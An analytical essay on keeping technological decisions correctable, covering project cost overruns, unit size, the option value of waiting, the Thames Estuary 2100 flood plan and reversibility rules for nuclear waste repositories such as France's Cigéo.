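After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA grounded the fleet for 32 months. The government had been running down its supply of other rockets, and two of the remaining types failed that spring. The Air Force had ordered ten large rockets as a backup in 1985, but the first did not fly until 1989.

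The shuttle fits Collingridge's account well, but he discusses it in a book subtitled *Big Organizations, Big Decisions, Big Mistakes*, which suggests that he chose cases that had gone badly. Showing that the signs predict trouble requires records of many projects, including successful ones.

### Cost overruns and unit size

Ansar and colleagues examined 245 large dams built in 65 countries between 1934 and 2007. The average dam took 8.6 years to build, and three-quarters of the dams cost more than planned. The median overrun was 27 per cent, but the average was 96 per cent, because one dam in ten cost more than three times its estimate.

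Planners typically expected a dam's benefits to be 1.4 times its costs. A 40 per cent rise in cost would therefore cancel a typical dam's net benefit if nothing else changed. The table compares the dams with other projects on this measure.

| | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share at least 40% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 239 | 22% | 14% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 39 | 37% | 25% |
| Large dams | 245 | 96% | 47% |
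| Rail | 79 | 44% | Just over 50% |

Ansar and colleagues conclude that nearly half the dams were failed investments before they began operating. This estimate is approximate because it applies the typical benefit-to-cost ratio to every dam. A dam expected to return twice its cost would still be worth building after a 40 per cent overrun, while one with a ratio of 1.1 would lose money after a 15 per cent overrun. The comparison also doesn't test the effect of unit size, since all four kinds of project are large.

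Flyvbjerg's later, much larger collection of projects includes smaller units. In a 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, he put the average cost overrun at 1 per cent for solar power and 13 per cent for wind, compared with 75 per cent for hydroelectric dams and 120 per cent for nuclear power.

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar division in the cost records of 350 electricity projects. The risk of a cost overrun tended to rise with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants, but to fall for solar and wind. A large solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so its builders get plenty of practice at the same task. This suggests qualifying Collingridge's first sign, because a large project seems to be less of a problem if it consists of small, standard units.

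Wilson and colleagues also compared a wide range of energy technologies by the cost of one unit. Cheaper units tended to have shorter lives and fewer parts, and unit cost accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in lifetime and 77 per cent of the variation in the number of parts. Shorter lives make correction easier, because owners will soon need to replace the equipment anyway. Cheaper units also tended to spread through their markets faster, but unit cost accounted for only 22 per cent of the variation in speed. These are simple correlations that leave out other influences, such as profitability. Rapid spread also carries a risk, because a product may reach everybody before anyone notices that it is harmful.

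### Whether small units cost more

Large plants are usually built because they often cost less per unit of output. But small units can become cheaper through mass production. *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) compared the learning rates of 41 technologies, from air conditioners to power stations. It found that a unit one-tenth the size had a learning rate about 1.5 percentage points higher. The fitted curve gives learning rates above 17 per cent for units smaller than 10 kilowatts and below 11 per cent for units larger than 100 megawatts.

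The relationship is loose: size accounts for only 22 per cent of the variation, and the relationship looks different within groups of technologies. *Demand technologies show high learning rates*, a chart from the United Nations' climate panel (IPCC), uses the same 41 technologies, so it adds no independent support.

Small units may have to be built in very large numbers before they cost as little per megawatt as a large plant. Engineers often assume that a plant's cost rises with the 0.6 power of its size. On that assumption, the first 10-kilowatt unit costs 100 times as much per megawatt as a 1,000-megawatt plant. If the cost of small units falls 17 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, the 100,000th unit, the last one needed to match the large plant's output, still costs about 4.5 times as much per megawatt. The two costs become equal after about 28 million small units,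 or 280 gigawatts.

A country developing its own small generator could not hope to install that much capacity, but the world now installs more solar capacity than that every year. Small units can therefore be economical if they are standard products with a huge market. Larger factories and larger generating plants have both lowered costs in the past. Wilson and colleagues report that larger factories explain over a third of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 2001 and 2012, while larger plants explain almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970.

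### How much corrigibility is worth buying

Croy objects that Collingridge's advice depends on the kind of prediction Collingridge thought impossible. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, or therefore known which design was the most corrigible. Croy adds that future mistakes may be too rare or trivial to justify the expense, and that people in a hurry, such as those looking for a cure for AIDS, may reasonably choose a less flexible approach.

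The objection is partly right. Planners know a plant's price, construction time and resale value long before they know what will go wrong with it, so they can compare how much they would lose by abandoning one plant or another. They know much less about the harm a plant might do to others. A refrigerator that used CFCs had none of Collingridge's four signs, since it was small, cheap and quick to make, and needed only an ordinary electricity supply. The signs help planners judge how hard it is to abandon equipment, but not how hard it is to undo the harm the equipment has already done.

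Croy prefers a more modest rule that some, but not necessarily all, of the technologies under development should be corrigible. This combines corrigibility with diversity and limits the drawbacks of both.

Other critics say that Collingridge neglected power and institutions. He replied that the story of technology obviously includes them, and he did blame experts who work for governments and large organizations for being too optimistic. But Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over it. The Yacyretá dam shows why this matters, since low control costs are of little use if the people who could make the correction prefer to carry on.

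### When small steps are impossible or too dangerous

Some goods have no small-scale substitute. Wilson and colleagues give long-distance flights and steel and cement manufacture as examples. They also note that a solar lantern and a grid connection both provide access to electricity but affect people's lives very differently. Collingridge's answer was to avoid decisions that cannot be taken in small steps. A power company choosing between a dam and solar panels can reasonably follow this advice, but a country that needs steel cannot. Genus and Stirling concede that the advice is also hard to reconcile with the need for rapid, large-scale change to limit global warming.

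Trial and error also works only if people can survive the errors. Collingridge saw nuclear power as a leading example of his dilemma, but *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, counts it among the successes of risk management. Reactors are few, competent organizations usually run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The article attributes about 4,000 projected cancer deaths to the Chernobyl accident and almost none to radiation from Fukushima. It puts deaths from American coal power at 13,200 in 2010 alone.

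Deaths are only one measure, and both Fukushima and the cracked French pipes were very expensive to deal with. Still, the comparison shows a weakness in the preference for small units, since a regulator can inspect a few hundred reactors much more thoroughly than a billion cars. If one mistake could do permanent harm worldwide, small units help only if people can contain the first trials. According to the article, even for ordinary pollution, letting regulation catch up later works only if nature does not suddenly collapse in the meantime.

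Small units can become as entrenched as large ones, because other equipment comes to depend on the standards that make them cheap. Small technologies spread rapidly in Wilson and colleagues' data, but cars were an exception because they required new roads and changed how people organized their lives.

The history of leaded petrol shows that errors can be easier to correct when a technology consists of small units that are replaced as they wear out. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and public health experts soon warned that it was dangerous. One scientist, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on lead, and his findings led to what Genus and Stirling call an erroneous limit for safe exposure. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The change was affordable partly because new cars could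 run on unleaded petrol while the old ones wore out. But replacing cars one at a time does much less to reduce a city's dependence on driving, because its roads and suburbs last far longer than cars.

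## The value of keeping options open

Leaded petrol was relatively easy to abandon because drivers replaced their cars anyway. A government that fells an old forest to build a road cannot reverse the decision, so it can avoid a mistake only by waiting. Two papers from 1974 worked out the value of being able to wait.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of natural areas that people might later wish they had preserved. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both concluded that if planners will know more later, an irreversible act removes their chance to use that knowledge, a loss that an ordinary comparison of expected values omits. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible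 decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −80. The planner can wait and find out which, at a cost of 10. The table also includes a version of the project that the planner can undo, for a total loss of $c$.

| | Good case (60%) | Bad case (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, permanently | 100 | −80 | 28 |
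| Wait, then build only in the good case | 90 | −10 | 50 |
| Build now, undo in the bad case | 100 | −$c$ | $60 - 0.4c$ |

Waiting is worth 50, compared with 28 for building now. An ordinary appraisal would miss this because it would compare 28 with zero and recommend building. If the planner waited and learned nothing, the project would be worth 18, which is 28 less the waiting cost of 10. Economists call the difference between 50 and 18 the quasi-option value. This value of 32 is the loss of 80 that waiting could avoid, multiplied by its 40 per cent probability, and it does not depend on the size of the gain in the good case. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gives the corresponding rule for business, which is that a firm should invest now only if deferring would cost more than the expected value of the information. Here deferring costs 10 and the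 information is worth 32, so the planner should wait.

This figure is easy to confuse with the planner's gain from being allowed to wait, which is 22 because the best result rises from 28 to 50. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes the quasi-option value from the value of information in the whole decision, which is 22 in this case. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how the 1974 idea relates to the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in the study of investment. Their measure also comes to 22 in the example, so two analysts who agree about a project can still give it different option values if they use different measures.

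Building first is better than waiting if the loss $c$ is below 25. This loss includes Collingridge's control cost, the money already spent and any harm the project did before its removal. If $c$ were zero, the planner would have no reason to wait. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* similarly concludes that uncertainty does not affect the timing of a fully reversible business investment.

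### What waiting requires

Waiting is worthwhile only if the knowledge arrives soon enough. If each year of waiting costs 10, the planner should wait if the answer will take three years, when waiting is worth 30, but not if it will take four, when waiting is worth 20. The harm from DES took a generation to appear, so no plausible delay would have revealed it.

The study's result must also be fairly reliable. If a study costs 10 and is right 80 per cent of the time, acting on its result is worth 31.6, only slightly more than building at once. If it is right less than about 76 per cent of the time, it is not worth waiting for.

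Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". With many technologies, however, people discover the faults by using them. If only building the project would reveal whether it is good, waiting is worth 18 and building is worth 28. A pilot project may be better than either. If it costs $k$ and settles the question, it is worth $60 - k$, so the planner should be willing to pay up to 32 for it. But a pilot can reveal only the faults that appear on a small scale and within its lifetime. The French reactors ran for decades before anyone found the cracks in their pipes.

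Finally, keeping an option open helps only if somebody acts on the news. Suppose undoing the project would cost 10. Building first is then worth 56, which is better than waiting. But officials often find it harder to demolish something than to refuse permission for it. If they would always refuse permission after bad news, but would leave a bad project standing more than about 21 per cent of the time, waiting is better. The World Bank, for example, did not stop the Yacyretá dam even when it had good reason to.

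The result is less certain when planners choose how much to build rather than whether to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the result holds more widely than economists had recognized, but finds that it fails when people strongly prefer steady consumption from year to year. It holds if information becomes more valuable as the planner keeps more flexibility.

### Opposed irreversibilities in climate policy

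Option value can count for or against caution, because precautions can be irreversible too. Environmentalists have often used it to argue for caution, but according to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, both the costs of a policy and the benefits it protects may be impossible to recover. Spending on equipment is an example when the equipment cannot be converted to another use.

In climate policy, both delay and early action can have irreversible consequences. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so delay can cause permanent harm. But a country that closes coal plants and builds expensive replacements cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild.

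Suppose there is a chance $p$ that warming will be severe. Waiting to find out causes permanent damage $D$ if it is, while acting now wastes a sunk cost $K$ if it is not. If the government will do the right thing once it knows, it should act now when

$$pD > (1-p)K \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{K}{K+D}$$

If $D$ is 80 and $K$ is 30, acting now is better once the chance of severe warming exceeds 27 per cent. If the government could recover half its spending, the threshold would fall to 16 per cent. A reversible precaution is therefore easier to justify than a permanent one, even when the two are equally effective.

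In 1996 the economist Charles Kolstad argued that sunk investment matters more than people expected and accumulated emissions matter less. A country that emits too much this decade can compensate by emitting less in the next. The irreversibility of emissions matters only if people later want to take more carbon dioxide out of the air than they put in. Investment in pollution control is a problem in the same way if planners later want to undo it, which Kolstad thought was more likely. On this view, the prospect of learning more can be a reason to invest less in pollution control at first.

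The reasoning is sound, but its premise has become less plausible. Many recent scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C by 2100 include large removals of carbon dioxide, so planners may well reach the limit on emissions. The argument also assumes that harm grows smoothly with the stock of gas. If an ice sheet starts an unstoppable collapse, deeper emissions cuts in the next decade do not make up for having emitted too much earlier.

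Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues that most business investment is especially sensitive to risk because it is irreversible and can be postponed. In 2000 he applied similar reasoning to environmental policy and found that the two irreversibilities have opposite effects. Theory alone cannot determine which is stronger, because that depends on the size of each loss.

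His earlier work suggests another drawback of delay. A government that keeps its climate policy open for ten years gains flexibility, but it also gives companies a reason to postpone clean investments that would lose money if the policy changed. Postponing investment can also slow learning. Solar panels became cheap partly because people bought them when they were expensive, so prices might still be high if everyone had waited for them to fall.

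### What survives under ignorance

Calculating the value of keeping an option open requires a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. Under ignorance the planner has neither. This weakens the case for waiting more than the case for reversibility, because people who wait usually have a question in mind. A refrigerator maker who delayed using CFCs for five years in the 1930s would have had no reason to study the stratosphere. The 1974 warning about ozone depletion followed measurements of CFCs that had already accumulated in the air, so learning of the danger depended on using them.

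The ability to undo a project is useful whatever goes wrong. In the example, building first is better than waiting if the chance of trouble is less than the cost of waiting divided by $c$. If waiting costs 10 and $c$ is 25, the threshold is 40 per cent, and the planner can use it without knowing what the trouble would be. The least reliable figure is $c$, because it includes harm that the planner cannot estimate in advance.

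The economist David Kreps asked in 1979 whether a person can sensibly want flexibility without being able to say what it is for. In his model, the person first chooses a menu and later picks one option from it. Kreps imposed two main conditions. A larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it includes. And if adding certain options does not improve a menu, adding them to a larger version of that menu doesn't help either. He proved that anyone who satisfies these conditions behaves as if they valued each menu $M$ by

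$$V(M) = \sum_s \max_{x\in M} u(x,s)$$

Here $s$ runs over a set of future circumstances, and $u(x,s)$ is the value of option $x$ in each. Suppose a city can sign a contract for trams, for buses, or for a later choice between them:

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trams only | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Buses only | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Either | 10 | 7 | 17 |

The city would pay up to 5 more for the flexible contract than for trams alone. Its officials don't have to describe the two circumstances, because Kreps infers them from how the officials rank the contracts. In 1992 he reinterpreted the model as an account of unforeseen contingencies.

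Many different sets of circumstances could explain the same rankings. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) solved this problem in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* by letting menus include gambles between options, which gives more rankings to work with. The set of circumstances is then essentially unique, and its size measures how uncertain the person is about future contingencies. Their model also covers people who want fewer options. For example, a government that expects its successors to give in to lobbying may prefer a treaty that bans a chemical to a law that lets each minister decide.

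The model cannot separate probabilities from values, which Sadowski (2013) describes as the standard indeterminacy of such models. If Circumstance 1 were half as likely but everything in it mattered twice as much, the city would rank the contracts in the same way. Ahn and Sarver show in *Preference for flexibility and random choice* that a researcher can recover the probabilities by also observing the person's later choices, provided that the person correctly anticipated those choices, a strong assumption under ignorance.

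These results show that someone can be consistent in paying for flexibility without listing the reasons. They describe the person's preferences, not what will happen, so they do not show that the flexibility will be worth its price. Someone also has to think of the options on the menu. If neither trams nor buses can cope with what happens, the city has paid 5 for nothing. And it is hard to write a contract for events that nobody can describe, a problem that Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, leave open.

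### Rosenhead's robustness measure

The British operational researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and his colleagues proposed a measure that needs neither probabilities nor preferences over menus. Planners list the long-term plans they would find acceptable and count how many remain possible after the first decision:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{acceptable plans still reachable}}{\text{all acceptable plans}}$$

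Rosenhead's measure scores a first step by the fraction of acceptable plans it keeps open. Suppose planners have ten acceptable plans. A step that leads to the best plan but rules out seven others scores 0.3, while a step that rules out only the best plan scores 0.9. Rosenhead wanted planners to weigh this difference against expected performance, especially when they had little confidence in the forecasts that made one plan look best. A companion measure, debility, is the fraction of unacceptable outcomes that remain possible after the first step.

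The measure shares the Shannon index's problem with categories, since planners can raise a score by splitting one reachable plan into several similar ones. It also counts only plans that somebody has thought of. As with $D$, using it against ignorance requires an untested assumption, here that a decision that keeps more listed plans open will also keep more unlisted ones open.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

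London's flood defences show how planners can keep options open for decades. The Thames Barrier, in service since the early 1980s, closes when a forecast tide would overtop the river walls upstream. Rising seas will eventually make it inadequate, but nobody knows exactly when. The Environment Agency, which manages the barrier, published a long-term plan for the estuary in 2012. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes the plan as an early example of "adaptive pathways", possible sequences of works with rules for switching between them.

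The agency has fixed the heights to which owners must raise each stretch of wall, but not the dates. If the sea rises faster, the heights stay the same and the deadlines move forward. The agency reviews its indicators every five years, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk, and updates the plan every ten. It sets the date for each decision by working back from when the present defences will fall short:

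$$\text{decision date} = \text{date the defence falls short} - \text{time needed to replace it}$$

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the end of the century. Four have similar balances of costs and benefits: upgrading the barrier, upgrading it later and storing flood water on marshes until then, building a new barrier at Long Reach, and building one at Gravesend Reach. If a developer built over either the Long Reach site or the marshes, three of the four would remain, a robustness of 0.75. But Gravesend Reach is a close substitute for Long Reach, while no other option would store flood water. A planner should probably worry more about losing the marshes, though the storage option also needs more reliable flood forecasts than the agency has now.

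In 2012 the agency favoured upgrading the barrier or building at Long Reach. By its 2023 update, the costs and benefits of the options had moved closer together, so it kept them all open. If it had discarded the others in 2012, it would have lost two that now look about as good. But until it chooses one, the agency needs rights to land for every option, in an area where demand for land is very high.

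The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the changes in the second column below. The last column is from a Financial Times report, which The Greenwich Wire (2026) covered in August 2026.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update | Officials' reported view, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 | – |
| Raise walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 | – |
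| Choose the long-term option | 2050 | 2040 | – |
| Have it working | 2070 | 2070 | 2050–2060 |

The upstream deadline moved because the barrier closes so often. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan expected, so there was no reason to change the 2070 date. But each closure leaves less time for maintenance and makes the barrier less reliable, and higher walls upstream would let the agency leave it open on more tides. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, when storm tides coincided with heavy river flows. According to Rosanes's *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, closures could reach 50 every year by 2035, fifteen years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

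The Environment Agency has cheaper ways to gain time. Its *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* sets out plans to make tidal forecasts more accurate by 2030, to avoid closing the Thames Barrier unnecessarily, and to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods by 2035. Raising the walls will be harder, because the agency is responsible for only 12 per cent of the estuary's more than 3,000 defences, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). Rosanes reports that some officials doubt whether they can get enough landowners to cooperate.

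On 6 August 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review, the latest of its five-yearly checks, to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). The picture in the Financial Times report is more worrying than in the 2023 update. According to the Financial Times, senior officials told ministers that heavier use was wearing out the Thames Barrier faster than expected and that replacing it would cost at least £20 billion, up from earlier public estimates of £6–9 billion. Inflation and better estimates may explain part of the increase, so it does not measure the cost of waiting.

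A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. If it takes that long and London needs it between 2050 and 2060, the agency must decide between 2020 and 2030, at least ten years before the 2040 deadline. An upgrade might be quicker, and the agency has said it could decide before 2040. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticizes the agency's "wait-and-see attitude" and notes that the present barrier took 31 years to complete after the 1953 flood.

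The threats to the barrier are uncertain rather than unknown, since the agency was already monitoring the sea and the condition of its defences. An unforeseen problem would be harder to manage if it gave less warning than the agency needed to build a replacement, because the agency could then have four good options but not enough time to complete any of them.

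## Reversibility required by law in nuclear waste disposal

The Environment Agency keeps its options for the Thames open as a matter of planning, but several countries legally require nuclear waste disposal to be reversible. They require this even though a disposal facility should need no attention once it is finished.

A geological repository is a network of tunnels several hundred metres underground, in clay, granite or salt, where a country permanently disposes of its most radioactive waste. Some of the waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, far longer than any institution has lasted. Engineers therefore rely on passive safety, which means using barriers that work without human care: the solid material that holds the radioactive elements, a metal container, often a layer of clay around it, and the rock itself.

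The barriers are complete only when the tunnels are filled and the shafts are sealed. Until then the site needs ventilation, pumps, guards and people who know how to run it. But filling the tunnels also makes the waste harder to reach, so a government that wants to be able to remove it has to postpone the step that makes the site safe to leave unattended.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) studied this conflict for four years with specialists from 15 countries. Its final report, *Reversibility and Retrievability (R&R) for the Deep Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2011), records general agreement that a closed repository must qualify for a licence without relying on the possibility of retrieving the waste. Being able to retrieve waste does not justify burying it before the safety case is convincing.

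### From open tunnel to closed repository

The NEA defines reversibility as the ability to reverse or reconsider decisions while a repository is being developed, and retrievability as the ability to recover waste after emplacement. A parliament can reverse a decision without moving any waste, for example by cancelling a planned section before it is dug. After closure, people could still recover the waste by mining down to it. The NEA treats this as a harder form of retrieval, while German law uses a separate term, *Bergung*.

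British usage is different again. *Retrievability considerations for geological disposal*, by the government's advisory committee on radioactive waste (CoRWM), uses "reversibility" to mean removing waste packages by reversing the emplacement process, which the NEA would call retrieval.

To make the differences easier to explain, the NEA drew up a scale that follows the waste through six stages. The NEA intended the scale to aid public discussion and tested it with people in several countries.

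| Stage | Where the waste is | What retrieval would involve | What keeps people safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a store, before disposal | Ordinary handling | Mostly staff and maintenance |
| 2 | In an open disposal cell | Running the emplacement machines in reverse | Staff, with some help from the barriers |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Removing the plug first | Barriers around the cell, with staff nearby |
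| 4 | In a sealed zone of many cells | Digging out the access tunnels | Mostly barriers, with monitoring |
| 5 | In a closed repository | New shafts and tunnels | Barriers alone, though monitoring may continue |
| 6 | In the distant future, as containers decay | Mining waste that may have lost its packaging | Barriers alone |

Retrieval never becomes strictly impossible on this scale, but it becomes slower, more expensive and more dangerous. A European research project described by CORDIS, the European Union's research database, estimated that the conditions retrieval requires, undamaged packages and a record of each one's location and contents, will hold for a few centuries at best.

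### Three French acts

France has the most detailed law on the subject. The process that led to it began in February 1990, when the prime minister's office stopped the national waste agency, Andra, from working at its candidate sites after strong local protests. According to Vie publique's *Traitement des matières et déchets radioactifs dans les discours publics*, the government then asked a member of parliament, Christian Bataille, to review the research.

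The bill that reached the Sénat, France's upper house, in 1991 would have allowed only an act of Parliament to authorize irreversible underground storage of any kind of waste. The final act, *LOI no 91-1381 du 30 décembre 1991* (Journal officiel, 1992), made a weaker commitment. It ordered up to fifteen years of research into "reversible or irreversible" deep disposal, long-term surface storage, and ways to separate and transmute long-lived elements. For dangerous products in general, permits for deep underground storage had to be temporary, and operators had to remove the products when the permits expired, unless a later law provided otherwise.

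In 2006 Parliament made reversibility a condition of any deep repository for radioactive waste. The government had to propose a law setting the terms of reversibility before it could issue a construction permit. "As a precaution", the permit had to set a minimum period of reversibility of at least 100 years. Only an act of Parliament could authorize final closure. The 2006 act did not define reversibility.

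The 2016 act defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating a repository section by section, or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. This includes the possibility of recovering packages already in place, but only by methods and for a period consistent with the strategy for operating and closing the site. The definition appears in the file for *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC* (2023) of the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court.

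An earlier bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, would have required reversibility to guarantee that waste packages could be recovered for a given period. Under the wording Parliament adopted, how long retrieval must remain possible depends partly on the operator's closure strategy. French law thus requires Andra to be able to retrieve the waste, although another part of the environmental code, reproduced by Prévention BTP, defines disposal as placing waste in a potentially permanent facility "without intention" of removing it later.

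The article also does not state when the 100-year minimum begins. If it ran from a permit issued in 2027 and the first waste arrived in 2050, 23 years would have passed before there was anything to retrieve. If it ran from the first delivery, it would end in 2150. But Andra expects to emplace most of the high-level waste, which is the most dangerous, only from about 2080, after it has cooled, so the minimum would cover that waste for about 70 years. The permit can settle the starting date or set a longer period.

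The 2016 act also changed Parliament's role. The government can now issue the construction permit by decree, and a pilot phase follows. Andra then reports on the results, the safety authority and local councils give their opinions, and the government presents a bill adapting the terms of reversibility. The safety authority can allow full operation only after that. Parliament also keeps its vote on closure, which is probably more than a century away.

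In 2023 Meuse Nature Environnement and other associations challenged the article, arguing that it did not protect later generations' freedom of choice beyond the first hundred years. The constitutional court upheld the article.

### How Cigéo would meet the duty

Andra's planned repository, Cigéo, would lie 500 metres underground in a clay layer near Bure, in eastern France. La Gazette France's *Déchets nucléaires* puts the volume of waste at about 83,000 cubic metres and the first deliveries at around 2050.

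High-level waste would go into narrow horizontal cells lined with steel. Each package would have a thick steel container with ceramic runners, so that a robot could push it in and later pull it out. Intermediate-level waste would go into wider concrete vaults, in containers of standard shapes with enough space around them for handling machines. The linings have to last as long as the packages must remain retrievable, because clay slowly closes in on a tunnel and a bent lining could trap the packages. According to Andra's *Cigéo : toucher du doigt la réalité des alvéoles MA-VL*, the first demonstration vault for intermediate-level waste is under construction in the agency's underground laboratory.

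Andra would build the repository in sections over many decades, so that its successors could change the design of later sections or stop building. It must update its operating plan every five years in consultation with the public, and the law requires a review of reversibility at least as often. During the pilot phase, every package must remain easy to retrieve, and Andra must test retrieval. The demand for a pilot phase came from a public debate in 2013, according to the Sénat.

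The commission that ran the 2026 public inquiry asked for this phase to be limited to 6,000 packages and a restricted underground area, according to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo : L'avis favorable de la commission d'enquête*. The full inventory is more than 200,000 packages, so a mistake discovered during this phase would affect less than 3 per cent of them.

A pilot of this size would reveal common defects but could easily miss rare ones. If a fraction $f$ of packages has a defect that shows itself during the pilot, the chance of seeing at least one among $n$ packages is

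$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If one package in 1,000 has a defect, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that at least one of 6,000 packages has it. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 45 per cent, although the full repository would contain at least twenty defective packages.

The official cost estimate is now €33.36 billion, up from €25 billion in 2016. Much of the increase is inflation. Révolution Énergétique's *Déchets nucléaires : le coût du projet de stockage profond Cigéo enfle* reports that the old figure used 2012 prices and the new one uses 2025 prices, and that Andra puts inflation between the two at 20 to 30 per cent. In 2025 prices, the old estimate would be €30 billion to €32.5 billion, so the real increase is roughly 3 to 11 per cent. Initial construction accounts for €9.74 billion of the new total.

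The companies and agencies that produced the waste pay for Cigéo, but the inquiry commission listed package retrievability, unforeseen problems and monitoring after closure among the unfunded items. The construction budget presumably covers features such as steel linings, so the missing funding would mainly be for removing the waste and building somewhere to put it.

Andra applied for its construction permit in January 2023. In May 2026 a court in Nancy refused to suspend the public inquiry (Boursorama, *Déchets radioactifs*). Twenty-eight associations and about sixty residents had asked for at least 90 days, instead of 45, to deal with a file of more than 10,000 pages. The inquiry eventually ran from 18 May to 16 July and received 1,528 contributions in favour of the project and 1,548 against.

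The commission gave a favourable opinion in August, which the authorities made public on 14 September. It had two reservations, one that Parliament should receive the reversibility reviews every five years and the other about the limits on the pilot phase. As of early October 2026, Cigéo has no construction permit. The government still has to submit a draft decree to the nuclear safety authority and then to the Conseil d'État, the state's highest administrative court and legal adviser. La Gazette France expects these steps before the presidential election in spring 2027, while Révolution Énergétique gives 2027 or 2028 for the decree.

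### What other countries require

Other countries' rules differ in how long retrieval must remain possible and how easy it has to be.

| | What the rules require | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| France | Reversibility, with retrieval on terms consistent with the closure strategy | At least 100 years |
| United States | A design that allows retrieval of any or all of the waste | Retrieval can start up to 50 years after emplacement begins |
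| Germany | Planned retrieval, then the possibility of recovery | Until operation ends, then 500 years after closure |
| Switzerland | Retrieval "without undue effort" | Until closure |
| Finland | No retrieval requirement | – |
| Sweden | No retrieval requirement, but a safety analysis of any measure that makes retrieval easier | – |

The American Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 requires repositories to allow retrieval of spent fuel during "an appropriate period of operation", for reasons of health, safety or the environment, or to recover its valuable contents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for Yucca Mountain in Nevada set this period at 50 years. Under those rules, retrieval should take about as long as building and filling the repository did. The government stopped work on Yucca Mountain around 2010, so nobody has applied the rules to a working site.

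Germany wrote its requirements into a new Site Selection Act in 2017. According to the World Nuclear Waste Report (2019), the country had fought over a salt dome at Gorleben for about 40 years before it restarted its search for a site. The act defines reversibility as the possibility of changing course during the process to correct errors, which is very close to Collingridge's idea of corrigibility. The containers have to remain fit to recover for 500 years, much longer than the French minimum, but this requirement is easier to satisfy on paper because nobody has to keep a tunnel open.

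Switzerland's Nuclear Energy Act of 2003 makes easy retrieval a condition of the operating licence. *We do not expect the need to retrieve the radioactive waste*, by Nagra, the organization responsible for Swiss disposal, describes retrieval as emplacement in reverse. Nagra expects to monitor the repository for 50 years before sealing it. Recovery after sealing would still be possible but more complicated.

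In Finland, by contrast, a 1999 government decision required the operator to keep waste canisters retrievable, but the decree that replaced it in 2008 dropped the requirement. Under Finnish law, safety after disposal must not depend on surveillance of the site. Sweden never required retrievability. Both countries plan to put spent fuel in copper canisters surrounded by bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, and to fill the tunnels as they go.

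Retrieval may be possible even where the law does not require it. In 2000 the Swedish waste company SKB buried a full-sized, electrically heated canister in bentonite clay at its underground laboratory. In 2006 its engineers loosened the clay with salt water and lifted the canister out. The canister contained no radioactive waste and had been buried for six years, so the test shows only that the method works on an intact canister in good rock. French law would give a future government more occasions to ask for retrieval, but waste buried under the Swedish design may be about as recoverable in practice.

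### What operators have managed to take out

Asse II, a former salt mine in Lower Saxony, shows how hard retrieval is when nobody planned for it. Between 1967 and 1978, West German researchers put about 126,000 containers of low- and intermediate-level waste there, around 47,000 cubic metres in all. They stacked some containers and tipped others down slopes, then covered many of them with salt. Water began to enter from the surrounding rock in 1988, at about 12 cubic metres a day, and the weight above has been deforming the chambers.

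In 2010 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection concluded that removing the waste was the best option, because it could not show that the mine would be safe in the long term with the waste inside. In 2013 Parliament made retrieval a legal duty unless it would expose workers or the public to unjustifiable doses. In 2020 the company now in charge planned to start in 2033, after spending about €3.35 billion on a new shaft and other preparations. Changes in the flow of brine have since put that date in doubt, and the company has yet to begin removing the waste. The retrieved waste, with contaminated salt and new packaging, could fill up to 200,000 cubic metres, four times its original volume.

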